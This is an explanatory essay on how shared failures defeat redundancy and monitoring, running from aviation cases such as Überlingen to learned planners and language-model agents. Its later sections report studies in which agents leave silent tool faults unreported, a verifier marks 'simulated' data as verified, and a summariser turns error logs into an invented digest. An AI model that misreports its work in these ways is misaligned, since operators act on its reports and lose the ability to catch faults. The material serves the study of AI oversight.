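Extra satellites help only if their errors differ. In spoofing, a false transmitter that imitates all the signals consistently can make every group of satellites give the same wrong position, so the groups will still agree. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* describes spoofing and the jamming of satellite signals as a significant concern over the past decade. Websites that collect the positions aircraft broadcast can now map such events within a day or two, which helps investigators but is too late to help the pilot.

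Natural conditions can also cause shared errors. The ionosphere, a layer of charged particles in the upper atmosphere, delays signals from all the satellites. ICAO (2021) expected a second signal frequency to reduce the effects of ionospheric disturbance and radio interference, and additional constellations to reduce the risk of having too few satellites. The ionosphere delays each frequency by a different amount, so a receiver can calculate the delay by comparing them. Signals from additional satellites on the original frequency would also be delayed.

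### Three layers in air traffic control

Air traffic control uses separate systems to give different amounts of warning. Planning tools look up to about 20 minutes ahead, short-term conflict alert looks about two minutes ahead, and a collision-avoidance unit on board each airliner, TCAS, acts in the last minute. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft directly and needs no ground equipment. It first warns the pilots of traffic and then tells them to climb or descend, choosing opposite directions for the two aircraft.

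The layers still share components. Ground radar also gets an aircraft's altitude from its transponder, so a failed transponder can hide the aircraft from both the conflict alert and the on-board unit. An airliner carries only one TCAS unit, and at the time of the Überlingen accident, the rules allowed it to fly for up to 10 days with that unit broken.

That accident happened on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The Swiss centre in Zurich was controlling both. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, reconstructed the night in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

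| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:13–21:18 | Technicians switch the controller's workstation to a fallback radar mode for planned work, which removes the visual conflict alert |
| 21:23 | The same work cuts the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres |
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew call Zurich at 36,000 feet, the Boeing's altitude; the aircraft are 64 miles apart on crossing paths |
| About 21:33:00 | The visual alert would have appeared |
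| 21:33:24 | The conflict alert at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre goes off |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment at which a normal descent would preserve the required separation |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:35:00 | Zurich's audible alert is triggered, and nobody notices it |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

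### A missing alert in a mode the controller knew about

The controller knew that the workstation was in fallback mode and that this mode required seven miles of separation instead of five. But the screen did not show that the mode had removed the visual alert. BFU states in its findings that the controller was unaware of the removal, but in its analysis that the controller remembered it only later. Most Zurich controllers whom investigators interviewed did not fully know which functions the mode removed.

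A memorandum had announced the fallback mode but did not explicitly say that the alert would be lost, and it did not mention the telephone lines. The controllers on duty had not read the instructions, so BFU concluded that these omissions made no difference that night. A message on the workstation would still have reached them.

The main radar computer ran normally throughout, but technicians had cut its link to the screen, so it went on detecting conflicts that it could no longer display. A heartbeat from the computer would have shown no fault. The audible alert had its own link to a loudspeaker and still worked, but it was designed to sound only once separation fell below 6.5 miles, and by then the controller had already seen the conflict.

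The planning layer had also failed to show the danger. The printed strips for the two flights had arrived in good time, but they listed no common crossing point. The controllers had since cleared both aircraft to fly direct, so the strips no longer matched their paths. A second controller would normally have compared the strips with the radar but had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was working at two screens and trying to call an airport about a late arrival, using a faulty backup telephone system.

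Karlsruhe's alert was an independent check, and it worked. From 21:33:36 the controllers there tried 11 times to call Zurich, but heard a busy signal and then a ringing tone. Nobody had told them that the lines were off. Even if a call had connected immediately, Zurich would have had only 13 seconds before the last moment for a normal descent, whereas its own visual alert would have given it about 50. BFU judged that the visual alert would have drawn the controller's attention in time to prevent the loss of separation. It did not list the missing alert among the causes, because air traffic control has to be safe without that alert. It blamed the late instruction, the Tupolev crew's decision to follow the controller instead of TCAS, the night staffing, and unclear international rules on TCAS.

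Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. BFU found that the controller's instruction would also have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The controller didn't know what TCAS had told the crews, and missed the Boeing crew's radio report that they were descending. The two sources of advice were independent, and the Tupolev's crew followed the wrong one, the controller's. BFU could not establish why the commander did so. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS over a controller and develop automatic transmission of TCAS instructions to the ground.

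BFU recommended that controllers' workstations in Switzerland show when the conflict alert has failed or is unavailable, and that the audible alert sound until a controller acknowledges it.

### How shared failures add up

At Überlingen, one maintenance job disabled both the visual alert and the telephone lines that a neighbouring control centre needed to give a warning. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault disables two supposedly independent systems at once.

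Suppose that a planner and its monitor each fail with probability p, and that a fraction β of each one's failures are shared. The probability that both fail is

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that two separate failures coincide. If p is 1 in 1,000 and β is 10 per cent, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081, so both fail about once in 10,000 times. If their failures were independent, both would fail about once in a million times.

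| Share of failures in common | Both fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | 91,000 |
| 10 per cent | 9,900 |
| 50 per cent | 2,000 |
| 100 per cent | 1,000 |

When the shared fraction is 10 per cent, the shared term is more than 100 times the independent term, so improving the components helps less than most people expect. Making both systems ten times more reliable would reduce joint failures a hundredfold if they were independent, but here it reduces them only tenfold. Adding a third system with the same shared weakness brings almost no improvement. Cutting the shared fraction to 1 per cent helps about as much as making both systems ten times more reliable.

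Nobody knows β in advance. Engineers can estimate p by testing each system separately, but shared failures show up only when both systems face the same conditions, and few organisations have recorded enough joint failures to estimate β.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

N-version programming is one proposed way to get independent software. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. The idea dates from 1978 and relies on the teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of that assumption.

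Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not discuss the task with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

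In Knight and Leveson's experiment, more than one program failed in 1,255 test cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such cases. Eight programs failed together in two cases. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

In their tables, the average program failed about 700 times in the million cases, and the average pair failed together about 13 times. If failures were independent, the average pair would have failed together about 0.4 times. Pairing two programs therefore cut failures more than fiftyfold, but joint failures were still about 36 times as common as they would have been under independence.

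Pairs varied widely around that average. One program written at the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program written at the University of California failed on all of them too. Less than one shared failure would be expected by chance. Some other pairs never failed together.

Some shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. A program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Because the rest of their code differed, the mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every case where the second did. The specification did not cause the mistake. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves shared misconceptions.

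The experiment used students and a single problem, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. It also counted any joint failure, even if the programs gave different wrong answers, which a monitor comparing them would detect. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method's reliability might be lower than the theory predicts, and they advised against relying on it for life-critical systems until there was more evidence. Supporters of the method objected strongly. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson later accused some of them of misdescribing the work.

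Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that two programs fail independently when the required reliability is very high. If both fail together once in a billion hours, a tester would need to run them for about 114,000 years on average to see one joint failure.

The old objection to N-version programming was that three programs cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports renewed experiments now that language models write code cheaply. Versions written by one model may well share its misconceptions, as the members of an ensemble of trained models can, so these versions need the same test for joint failures as the students' programs.

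Using different information reduces β more dependably than hiring different programmers. An altimeter measures air pressure, so a satellite fault can't affect it. On the Cambrian Coast line, the data logger that staff now consult doesn't depend on the software thread that had stopped. The North American rule requires an alarm monitor to keep working when the alarm processor stalls, but the monitor may still read the same bad data as the processor.

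### A simple controller behind a complex one

A check can also differ from the planner by being much simpler. In run-time assurance, a monitor watches a complex planner and hands control to a simple backup before the system leaves a region that engineers have shown to be safe. It works as follows:

1. Engineers define the safe region, such as all positions in which two aircraft are at least five miles apart.
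2. They write a backup controller simple enough to verify thoroughly.
3. Before each of the planner's commands takes effect, the monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the system in the safe region afterwards.
4. If it could, the command goes ahead. If not, the monitor blocks the command and the backup takes over.

Engineers have to prove that the monitor switches to the backup early enough and that the backup works from that point. They can do this without proving that the planner is right or understanding how it works.

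The monitor may have to switch to the backup earlier than it seems. In the head-on example, the aircraft close at a quarter of a mile a second, and a backup that turns one of them by 30 degrees needs them to be at least 19.3 miles apart. The time the turn takes to develop adds about 3.3 miles. If the radar picture updates every 12 seconds, as Zurich's did, the monitor's positions may be three miles out of date. Allowing 15 seconds for the pilot to receive the instruction and start the turn adds another 3.8 miles. The monitor therefore has to switch at about 29 miles, roughly 97 seconds before separation is lost. If the planner was due to issue its own turn 80 seconds before, the monitor would take over every time, although the plan was sound. A wider margin causes more needless takeovers, but a narrower one can leave the backup too little room.

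Knight and Leveson describe two systems in service in the 1980s that used a simpler version of the idea, in which a disagreement between two programs triggered a safe response. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different processors controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the crew to land safely. In the Gothenburg area, a Swedish State Railways system turned signals red if its two programs disagreed.

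A fuller example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system flown on American F-16 fighters since 2014, where the pilot takes the place of the complex planner. The system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 from a dive over Arizona after the student pilot lost consciousness. This is good evidence for the principle, but the ground is much easier to model than a sector full of moving aircraft.

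The backup also needs a safe state to move to. A train can stop at a red signal, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, and turning away from one aircraft may lead it towards another. For a crowded sector, engineers would have to verify the backup against every nearby flight, which makes it more complex and harder to verify.

The monitor also needs accurate position data from a source other than the planner's state estimate. Otherwise, a frozen radar feed can cause both to classify a collision course as safe. The operator also has to be alerted each time the backup takes over, or a planner that fails every day will appear healthy as long as the backup keeps working.

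## Learned planners and language-model agents

Engineers write the rules that a conventional planner follows. For a learned planner, they choose a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and a training program adjusts those numbers until the formula's output matches recorded examples. SMART, the FAA's new flow planner, uses this kind of software to make its forecasts. A learned planner can be badly wrong even when its code works as intended, so there is no software fault to trigger an error message.

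### Wrong output from working software

Distribution shift occurs when current conditions differ from those in the recorded examples used to train a planner. Sometimes the inputs are new, as when a planner trained on three mild winters has to forecast arrivals through a jet stream stronger than any in its records. In other cases, the inputs look ordinary but lead to different outcomes. For example, if airlines start to descend earlier and more slowly to save fuel, an aircraft at a familiar height and speed will arrive a minute later than the records suggest. Engineers could look up the design limits of the Patriot battery at Dhahran, but often nobody has listed the limits of a learned planner.

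The probability a model attaches to a forecast is not a reliable warning of failure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the forecasts it rates at 90 per cent come true. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that large modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, whereas smaller, older ones were not. Confidence can even rise as the input moves away from the training data. Suppose a simple model combines its inputs into a score s and calculates the probability that a route will stay clear of storms as 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 2 gives 88 per cent. A day three times as far from the model's dividing line has a score of 6, which gives 99.8 per cent, even if the training data contained no such day.

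Training also doesn't correct failures that nobody measured. It reduces one number, such as the average error in arrival times, and a model can score very well on that number while missing a hazard that doesn't affect it. If the records label only conflicts between aircraft with flight plans, the model isn't trained to flag a stray balloon.

A narrow instruction can have a similar effect on a language model that is already trained. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, June 2026) tested four models on 64 radiology cases in text, each describing a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem, such as air trapped around a lung. When asked for all significant findings, the models almost always reported the second problem. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in 8 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the four, in 48 per cent.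 The effect was weaker for driving hazards, where it ranged from almost none to complete across seven models, and one flagship model kept reporting the hazards. The radiology cases were artificial, but the models could report the second problem when asked for all significant findings, and a test that scored only the nodule work-up would have missed these omissions.

### Disagreement among several models

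An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Training leads the models to nearly the same answer where examples are plentiful, but nothing forces them to agree where there are none, so a wide spread in their answers suggests that the planner is in a situation its training data didn't cover. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method for neural networks in 2017. Two years later, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared it with other ways of estimating uncertainty on increasingly distorted data. Ensembles did best on most measures, and about five models were enough, but every method became less reliable as the distortion grew.

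Spread understates the error when the models err together. If each model's error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, then on average

- the models differ from one another with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ);
- the average of M models is wrong by a standard deviation of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

Suppose five models predict arrival time, each with an error standard deviation of σ = 30 seconds and a correlation of ρ = 0.9 between their errors. Their predictions will typically fall within about 9.5 seconds of their average, but that average will typically be off by about 29 seconds. The close agreement makes the average look more accurate than it is. A frozen wind feed is worse, because every model gets the same outdated wind data and predicts the same wrong time.

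### Inputs unlike the training data

A monitor can also examine the inputs before the planner uses them. Checking each input against its usual range is easy but misses strange combinations. Suppose that wind speeds at two neighbouring altitudes normally rise and fall together, with a correlation r of 0.9. If x and y are their distances from average in standard deviations, the Mahalanobis distance d measures how unusual the pair is:

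d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²).

When both winds are two standard deviations above average, d is 2.1, and about one pair in eight is at least that unusual if the winds follow a normal distribution. When one wind is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, d is 8.9, which should almost never happen, although each wind alone is as plausible as before.

An input test does not check the model's answer. It raises an alarm on an unusual day that the planner may handle well, and it misses a change in how airlines fly their descents, because the inputs still look normal. The test also needs a threshold. If it flags the most unusual 1 per cent of healthy inputs and 30 aircraft arrive an hour, the operator gets a false alarm about every three hours.

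### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the late 1990s, puts an interval around a forecast and widens it until it covers a chosen share of outcomes. It works with any model. For the planner that forecasts arrival times 20 minutes ahead, the steps are:

1. Engineers set aside 99 recent forecasts that the training program did not use.
2. They calculate how many seconds each forecast was wrong by, early or late, and sort the errors by size.
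3. To cover 90 per cent of outcomes, they take the 90th smallest error. With a standard deviation of 30 seconds, it will be about 49 seconds.
4. The planner displays each new arrival time with a margin of 49 seconds either way.

For n past forecasts and a permitted miss rate α, the error bound is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. With 99 forecasts and a 10 per cent miss rate, that is the 90th smallest error. If a new error comes from the same conditions as those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest.

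That argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the next error is no different in kind from the last 99. The errors don't have to follow a normal distribution. Distribution shift breaks the exchangeability assumption. If the wind feed freezes and aircraft arrive 30 seconds late on average, the same 49-second margin covers only about 74 per cent of arrivals, while the display still shows 90.

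### Adjusting the interval as outcomes arrive

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a remedy in 2021, adaptive conformal inference. After each outcome, the software changes the miss rate that it uses for the next interval:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the target miss rate, α(t) is the current rate, and γ sets the size of each adjustment. The term err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside.

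Suppose that α = 0.10, γ = 0.02 and α(t) = 0.10, and that an aircraft arrives outside its interval. The rate falls to 0.10 + 0.02 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.082. The next interval must cover 91.8 per cent of the stored errors instead of 90 per cent, so the margin grows from 49 to 52 seconds. If the aircraft had arrived inside its interval, the rate would have risen to 0.102 and the margin would have shrunk by a fraction of a second. Nine arrivals inside the interval offset one outside it, as a 10 per cent target requires.

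The guarantee no longer depends on exchangeability. For any sequence of outcomes, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from the target by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

For the numbers above, the bound is 46/T. After a day with 720 arrivals, the miss rate must be within 6.4 percentage points of the target, so between 3.6 and 16.4 per cent. The rule does this by widening the interval as far as necessary, and the interval becomes infinite once α(t) falls below zero.

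When the wind feed freezes, the margin has to grow from 49 to about 69 seconds to restore 90 per cent coverage. With γ = 0.02, the rate makes half of its adjustment in about 16 arrivals, or half an hour, and it can't start adjusting until an affected aircraft arrives. After the adjustment, coverage is back to normal although the wind data are still wrong, so a monitor that checks only coverage will miss the fault. The monitor should also raise an alarm when the interval widens, just as a satellite receiver withdraws guidance when its protection level exceeds the limit.

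### Average coverage and rare cases

Both guarantees concern the average over all forecasts. Suppose that a planner makes 1,000 forecasts, 20 of them for aircraft near thunderstorms, where accurate arrival times matter most. If the intervals miss all 20 of those arrival times and only 80 of the other 980, coverage is still exactly 90 per cent.

Engineers can calibrate storm forecasts separately if they have data from enough storms. A finite interval with miss rate α requires at least 1/α − 1 past cases, which means nine for 90 per cent coverage and 99 for 99 per cent. To match the integrity risk that aviation authorities allow for satellite positions, one in 10 million, they would need almost 10 million forecasts, or 38 years of arrivals at 30 an hour. They could instead assume a shape for the distribution of errors, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption where they have the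 least data. Dividing the cases more finely cannot solve the problem completely either, because Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage in every individual situation unless its intervals are uselessly wide.

### Agents and faulty tools

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, calls a tool such as a database search, reads the result and repeats this until it finishes the task. The evidence on these agents comes from office and programming tasks, not control rooms. But agents depend on their tools as planners depend on their data feeds, and some of the text they produce reports whether something looked wrong.

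*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, October 2026) tested agents on 24 simulated tasks, including trading and travel booking, with one tool fault in each faulty trial. In some trials the tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a renamed input, and the agent received an error message. In others the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20 to 60 per cent too high or too low. The study ran 1,920 trials on six models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, each with and without extended reasoning. A language model then judged from each agent's text whether it had treated the result as a problem. The judge agreed with a human coder in 86 per cent of the trials that both coded.

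| What the tool returned | Trials analysed | Agent reported a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct value | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents reported silent faults 32 percentage points less often than faults with an error message. The last row suggests that even the 58.8 per cent reporting rate for silent faults overstates detection. If agents raise a needless concern 26.8 per cent of the time whether or not they have detected a fault, the true detection rate is (0.588 − 0.268)/(1 − 0.268), or about 44 per cent. The same correction gives 88 per cent for faults with an error message.

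The versions with extended reasoning reported faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the versions without it. They changed course after a fault 10.4 points more often, but recovered no more often. Kraishan also told the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result, but they still detected about 60 per cent of silent faults. The agents often reached the right end state despite a fault, because a wrong value that they only read affected only their report. Such errors still matter in planners, because the operator acts on the report.

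The newest model in the study was released in October 2025, a year before publication, so stronger models may detect more faults. An agent that noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it also counted as a miss.

### Silent failures behind passing tests

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, June 2026) describes a personal assistant that had run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. Between 9 April and 2 June the system had 22 silent incidents, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Its 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks reported no problem during most of these incidents. People found about 70 per cent of them by noticing something odd in the assistant's output, such as a shallow summary or a missing report.

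In one case, a malformed character caused an error, and a logging mistake stored the error messages as research notes. The language model that summarised the notes then wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. A conventional program would more likely have shown a blank or garbled page, which a reader might have questioned.

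In another case, the agent saved its notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The surrounding software reserved that name for a heartbeat protocol, which instructed the model to reply with a short confirmation if nothing needed attention. Another component removed such confirmations from outgoing messages. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although every component worked as designed.

The 60-day failure was a backup that the operating system had blocked. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, and the investigators' software recorded their empty output as normal. When a deliberately planted fault failed to trigger one of the checks, Wu found that 67 of them had run no code for months. Control rooms can use test events in the same way to find checks that are not running.

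Wu's corpus included only incidents that the automatic checks had missed at first, which partly explains the tests' poor results. The corpus also covers only one system with one human operator, and Claude helped to write both the incident reports and the paper. A review of 15 incidents is more informative. The checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them, and the checks added afterwards would stop 13 from recurring in much the same form. Most of the original misses involved something nobody had thought to check.

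### People checking an agent's work

Phillip Buckendorf, whose company supplies SMART, calls the human traffic manager "the judge" of its recommendations (KUNR, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, 2026). In October 2026, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how well people judge a coding agent's work (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026).

Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks detected in two, and had a silent defect that they missed in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could find the defect by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

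The researchers followed the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results through each stage of checking:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28, or 39 per cent. Nearly everyone checked something, so an employer who counted reviews would have concluded that oversight was diligent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

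Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round. In the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35. A visible failure helped only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That last figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Still, the pattern fits the 1993 complacency experiment, in which people whose automation sometimes did badly kept checking it.

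Participants who succeeded on silent-defect tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes per task, and those who failed took 5.8. A controller with one minute to accept or reject a turn has much less time than either group used, and a better display may not make up for that. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026) describes user studies of an interface that listed an agent's assumptions and the task's requirements. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

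*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., November 2026), an analysis of 695 reported incidents, found similar lapses, in which people had stopped supervising while the agent still performed as expected. All 12 of its failure types occurred both when people took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone, so requiring approval for every step is not a complete safeguard.

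### A second model as monitor

Developers often use another language model to check an agent's work. The clearest measured benefit comes from Shin's experiment, in which a separate critic with an open-ended instruction restored every finding that the first model had left out in 24 scenarios. The critic's true miss rate could still be substantial, because even if all 24 scenarios contained an omission, a critic that misses about one in nine would have a 5 per cent chance of catching them all.

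The record of a failed run often contains evidence that a second model could use to detect the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., November 2026) examined 95 failed runs of older multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven. The study estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have caught 74 per cent of the failures. This estimate is closer to an upper limit than to a measured result, because the study did not run such a judge and relied on a language model to annotate the runs.

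In 44 of the same runs, a verification step approved something wrong. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Other verifiers repeated the original mistake from the same inputs, or approved a good answer to the wrong question after an earlier agent had garbled the task. A daily monitor of this kind in Wu's system found real faults, including an invented claim, but it had two bugs of its own. One made it falsely report that the system had cut off text.

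A second model adds less the more errors it shares with the model it checks. Agents in Kraishan's study failed to report 41 per cent of the silent faults. If a second model missed the same proportion independently, both would miss 17 per cent, but if it missed exactly the same faults, both would miss 41 per cent. Two models with similar training data that read the same corrupted value will be closer to 41. Giving them separate information reduces the overlap, as in any common-cause failure. For an air traffic planner, that could mean giving the monitor raw radar positions and asking it to list every hazard, instead of showing it the planner's summary and asking whether the plan is good.

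### Project Bluebird

Air traffic control agents have undergone a more demanding kind of human test. Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which controls most British airspace. Its researchers built a digital twin, a simulation that reproduces British airspace and the exercises from NATS's training college. They tested two agents: Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers, and Falcon, which searches for efficient routes that satisfy safety constraints. Neither is a language model or a trained predictor.

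In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave agents the examination that trainees take on NATS's five-month basic course, leaving out some skills, such as speaking on the radio. Each agent controlled a fictional sector in three 30-minute exercises that the developers had not seen. Instructors watched, graded each competency on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A certified assessor then reviewed the reports and gave a final verdict.

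| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Instructors agreed fairly well with one another. When at least seven of them graded the same 19 recordings of trainees and agents, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59. They were as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

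Neither agent lost separation between aircraft, but both failed on safety. The course requires controllers to ensure separation, which means aircraft must stay apart even if the controller issues no further instructions. Hawk's report listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. The standard is relevant to silent failure because a planner may stop working after it issues a clearance. If it has cleared an aircraft to climb only to 1,000 feet below another, the two remain apart, but if it has cleared the aircraft to climb through the other's altitude and relies on turning it later, a silent stop can cause a collision.

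CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview with NATS researcher Richard Cannon, reports that the team had to shorten one agent's look-ahead time so it could keep up with the live exam. The agent then struggled with long-term planning. An operator might not notice, because a planner with a shorter look-ahead still issues instructions on time.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026) reports preliminary findings from sessions in which controllers watched both agents work. Each agent's display showed which other aircraft it had taken into account, and Falcon's also showed its plans. Controllers could see, for example, that Hawk needlessly treated one aircraft as a risk when it was catching up with another at only 12 knots. They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. A display like this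 could expose a silent failure if a controller notices that an obviously relevant aircraft is missing from the agent's list.

An examination provides very little evidence about rare failures. Its three half-hour exercises total an hour and a half. If an agent fails at random and examiners see no failures in that time, they can rule out only rates above about two failures an hour, with 95 per cent confidence. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 hours, they would need about 30,000 hours without a failure, or 60,000 exercises. The exercises would also have to include the conditions that cause the failures. The objectives for the agents include detecting their own errors, but none covers a frozen radar feed.

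Assessors learn more from each hour of testing when they grade weak margins as well as lost separation. Hawk's seven lapses in an hour and a half showed a flaw in its technique, even though it never lost separation. This works for flaws that often appear in a mild form. A 30-minute exercise would not reveal a clock error that grows unnoticed for 100 hours.

The project's next step is a live shadow trial. Before Easter 2025, Karp and Iannotta described a plan to give an agent real-time traffic data in 2026 while it instructed only simulated aircraft, so that researchers could compare it with the human controllers. In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) still listed the trial as an aim, and *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) named the very high level of assurance that air traffic control requires as the main barrier to live use.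 A shadow trial would expose the agent to real delays and gaps in the data, which an examination leaves out, but shadowing one sector around the clock for a year would provide only 8,760 hours. Also, once the agent and the controller give an aircraft different instructions, the simulated traffic no longer matches the real traffic, and researchers can't observe how the agent's plan would have turned out.

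## Setting the alarm threshold when failures are rare

A planner that is faulty in one hour of every 1,000 has about nine faulty hours in a year of round-the-clock operation and 8,751 healthy ones. A monitor should raise an alarm in those nine hours and stay quiet in the rest. Most monitors track a number, such as the count of missed heartbeats, the age of a reading or a cumulative sum of arrival errors, and compare it with a limit called the alarm threshold.

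Lowering the alarm threshold catches more faults, usually sooner, but also causes more false alarms. This trade-off is severe when failures are rare, because false alarms occur while the planner is healthy, which is nearly all the time.

### One fault in 1,000 hours

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm in 99 per cent of faulty hours and in 1 per cent of healthy ones. Over 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, the results are:

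| | Faulty hours | Healthy hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, which gives the monitor a positive predictive value of about 9 per cent. The operator gets an alarm about every four days, and a real one about every six weeks.

An alarm is still informative because it raises the probability of a fault from 0.1 to 9 per cent. If the monitor is working, the absence of an alarm lowers that probability to about 1 in 99,000.

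If a fraction b of hours are faulty, and the monitor raises an alarm in a fraction h of faulty hours and a fraction f of healthy ones, then

positive predictive value = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

Even a monitor that caught every fault would raise the share of real alarms only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. A more reliable planner lowers the share because its faults are rarer. With one faulty hour in 10,000, only about 1 per cent of the alarms are real. For at least half the alarms to be real, false alarms must be about as rare as the faults.

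The calculation treats each hour as one decision. A monitor that checks every 10 seconds makes 360 decisions an hour, and a 1 per cent false alarm rate per check would give 3.6 false alarms an hour.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose that the monitor's readings follow a normal distribution with the same spread whether the planner is healthy or faulty. A monitor that is wrong 1 per cent of the time in each state then has average readings 4.65 standard deviations apart. Raising its threshold gives these results:

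| Healthy hours with a false alarm | Faults caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 82% | 89% |
| 0.001% | 65% | 98% |

The best row depends on what each error costs. Total cost is lowest if the monitor raises an alarm whenever the reading is at least

((1 − b)/b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

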